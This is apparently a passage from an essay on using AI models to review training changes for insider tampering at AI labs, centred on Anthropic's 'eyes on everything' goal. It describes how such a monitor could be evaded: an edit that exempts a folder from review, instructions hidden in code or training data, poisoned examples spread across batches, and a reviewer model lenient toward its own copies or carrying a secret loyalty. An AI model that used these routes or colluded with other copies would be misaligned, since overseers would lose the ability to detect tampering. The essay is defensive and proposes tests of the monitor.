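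When tampering is rare, most warnings will be false even if the AI reviewer is very accurate. Suppose a laboratory makes 100,000 training changes a year and an insider tampers with one. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 1% of untampered changes will produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, or four each working day, and probably one real warning. A person who dismisses every warning will be right 99.9% of the time. Automating the first review can therefore move the rubber-stamping to the people who handle the AI's warnings.

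At 15 minutes each, four warnings take an hour a day, far less than the 100 hours needed to review 400 changes. The laboratory would have time for two people to investigate each warning separately, and could add seeded faults so that real problems are less rare.

### Whoever controls the reviewer

When people approve changes, an insider has to deceive or recruit at least one of them for each change. If an AI does the reviewing, someone who can edit its instructions could tell it to treat files from a certain folder as already checked. That one edit might let hundreds of bad files through without anyone else's approval.

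An insider without that access could try to manipulate the reviewer through the files it reads. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. Such instructions are even harder to spot in training data, because many ordinary examples also contain instructions to an AI model.

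Recent models are much harder to manipulate in this way. When Trajectory Labs tested this for Anthropic, none of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the company had developed the attacks against an older model, and the attacks were meant to make Claude do something harmful, such as leak data. Persuading a reviewer to overlook one odd example may be easier.

The reviewer's own training is another weakness. If the current Claude reviews the training data for the next one, a secret loyalty in the current model could lead it to approve data that passes the loyalty on. Using an older model for some of the reviews would help if it was trained before the tampering, though it would probably miss more of the ordinary faults.

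A laboratory can reduce these risks, at least from junior staff, by requiring two people to approve any change to the reviewer's instructions, model or thresholds, and by rerunning its seeded-fault tests after each change. Rerunning the tests is useful even if nobody is tampering, because Yang and colleagues found that models that caught more bugs overall could still miss some that an older model had caught.

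### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic aims to have central records by 1 January 2027 that would extend AI review beyond individual changes. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state and has kept the same goal and date since at least May 2026. The AI would look for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, a group that Anthropic says could include AI models as well as employees.

Central records could reveal things that no single review can. If an insider spreads 100 poisoned examples over ten batches, each batch may look fine, but a search across all ten could find unusual examples that resemble each other. The records could also show that one approver always handles the same colleague's changes, or that a run has read a file nobody submitted for approval.

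Anthropic thinks its models could automate much of the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By then, a copy of Claude might be the insider who alters a training run while another copy searches the records. Khullar and colleagues point out that when the models in their study were lenient towards their own work, the effects were similar to collusion, even though the models probably weren't scheming.

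Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee can read the full version. The company can also change its goals at any time, although it says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. thezvi, writing about the roadmap and Anthropic's safety policy, concludes that outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

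### Evidence that it works

If Anthropic announces in January that it has met the goal, outsiders will know that the records exist but not whether AI can find tampering in them. A year without a detected insider wouldn't show whether it can, either.

Anthropic could first test whether the records are complete by comparing them with a separate log of its chips' activity. This would check that every job appears in the records and that every file a job read had approval. A gap would show where someone could tamper with a model, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had.

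A second test would compare AI reviewers with people on training changes, as Anthropic has done with dangerous commands. AI reviewers, human approvers and human-AI pairs could each review the same set of changes, some with planted faults, including poisoned batches and rewards that a model can cheat. The results should include how many changes without faults each group rejected.

The whole system also needs a test against people who know how it works. A team could make 30 attempts to tamper with isolated test runs, some with a junior engineer's access and others with an executive's authority or through an AI agent. Some attempts should target the monitor itself. Anthropic would need to report how many attempts the system caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many false alarms people investigated in the same period. Catching an attempt only after the model's release should count as a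 failure.

Anthropic has published this kind of result for another safety goal, blocking help with biological weapons. It compared its automated attacks on the filters that block such help to the best attacks people had submitted for a reward, and reported that the automated ones did at least as well in all 24 comparisons.

For insider threats, though, the people running the test should come from outside the company, because an executive could otherwise suppress a bad result or learn which attempts to expect. Anthropic recently committed to giving embedded independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. These evaluators could design the attempts, keep them secret from the staff who run the monitor, and publish the miss rate.
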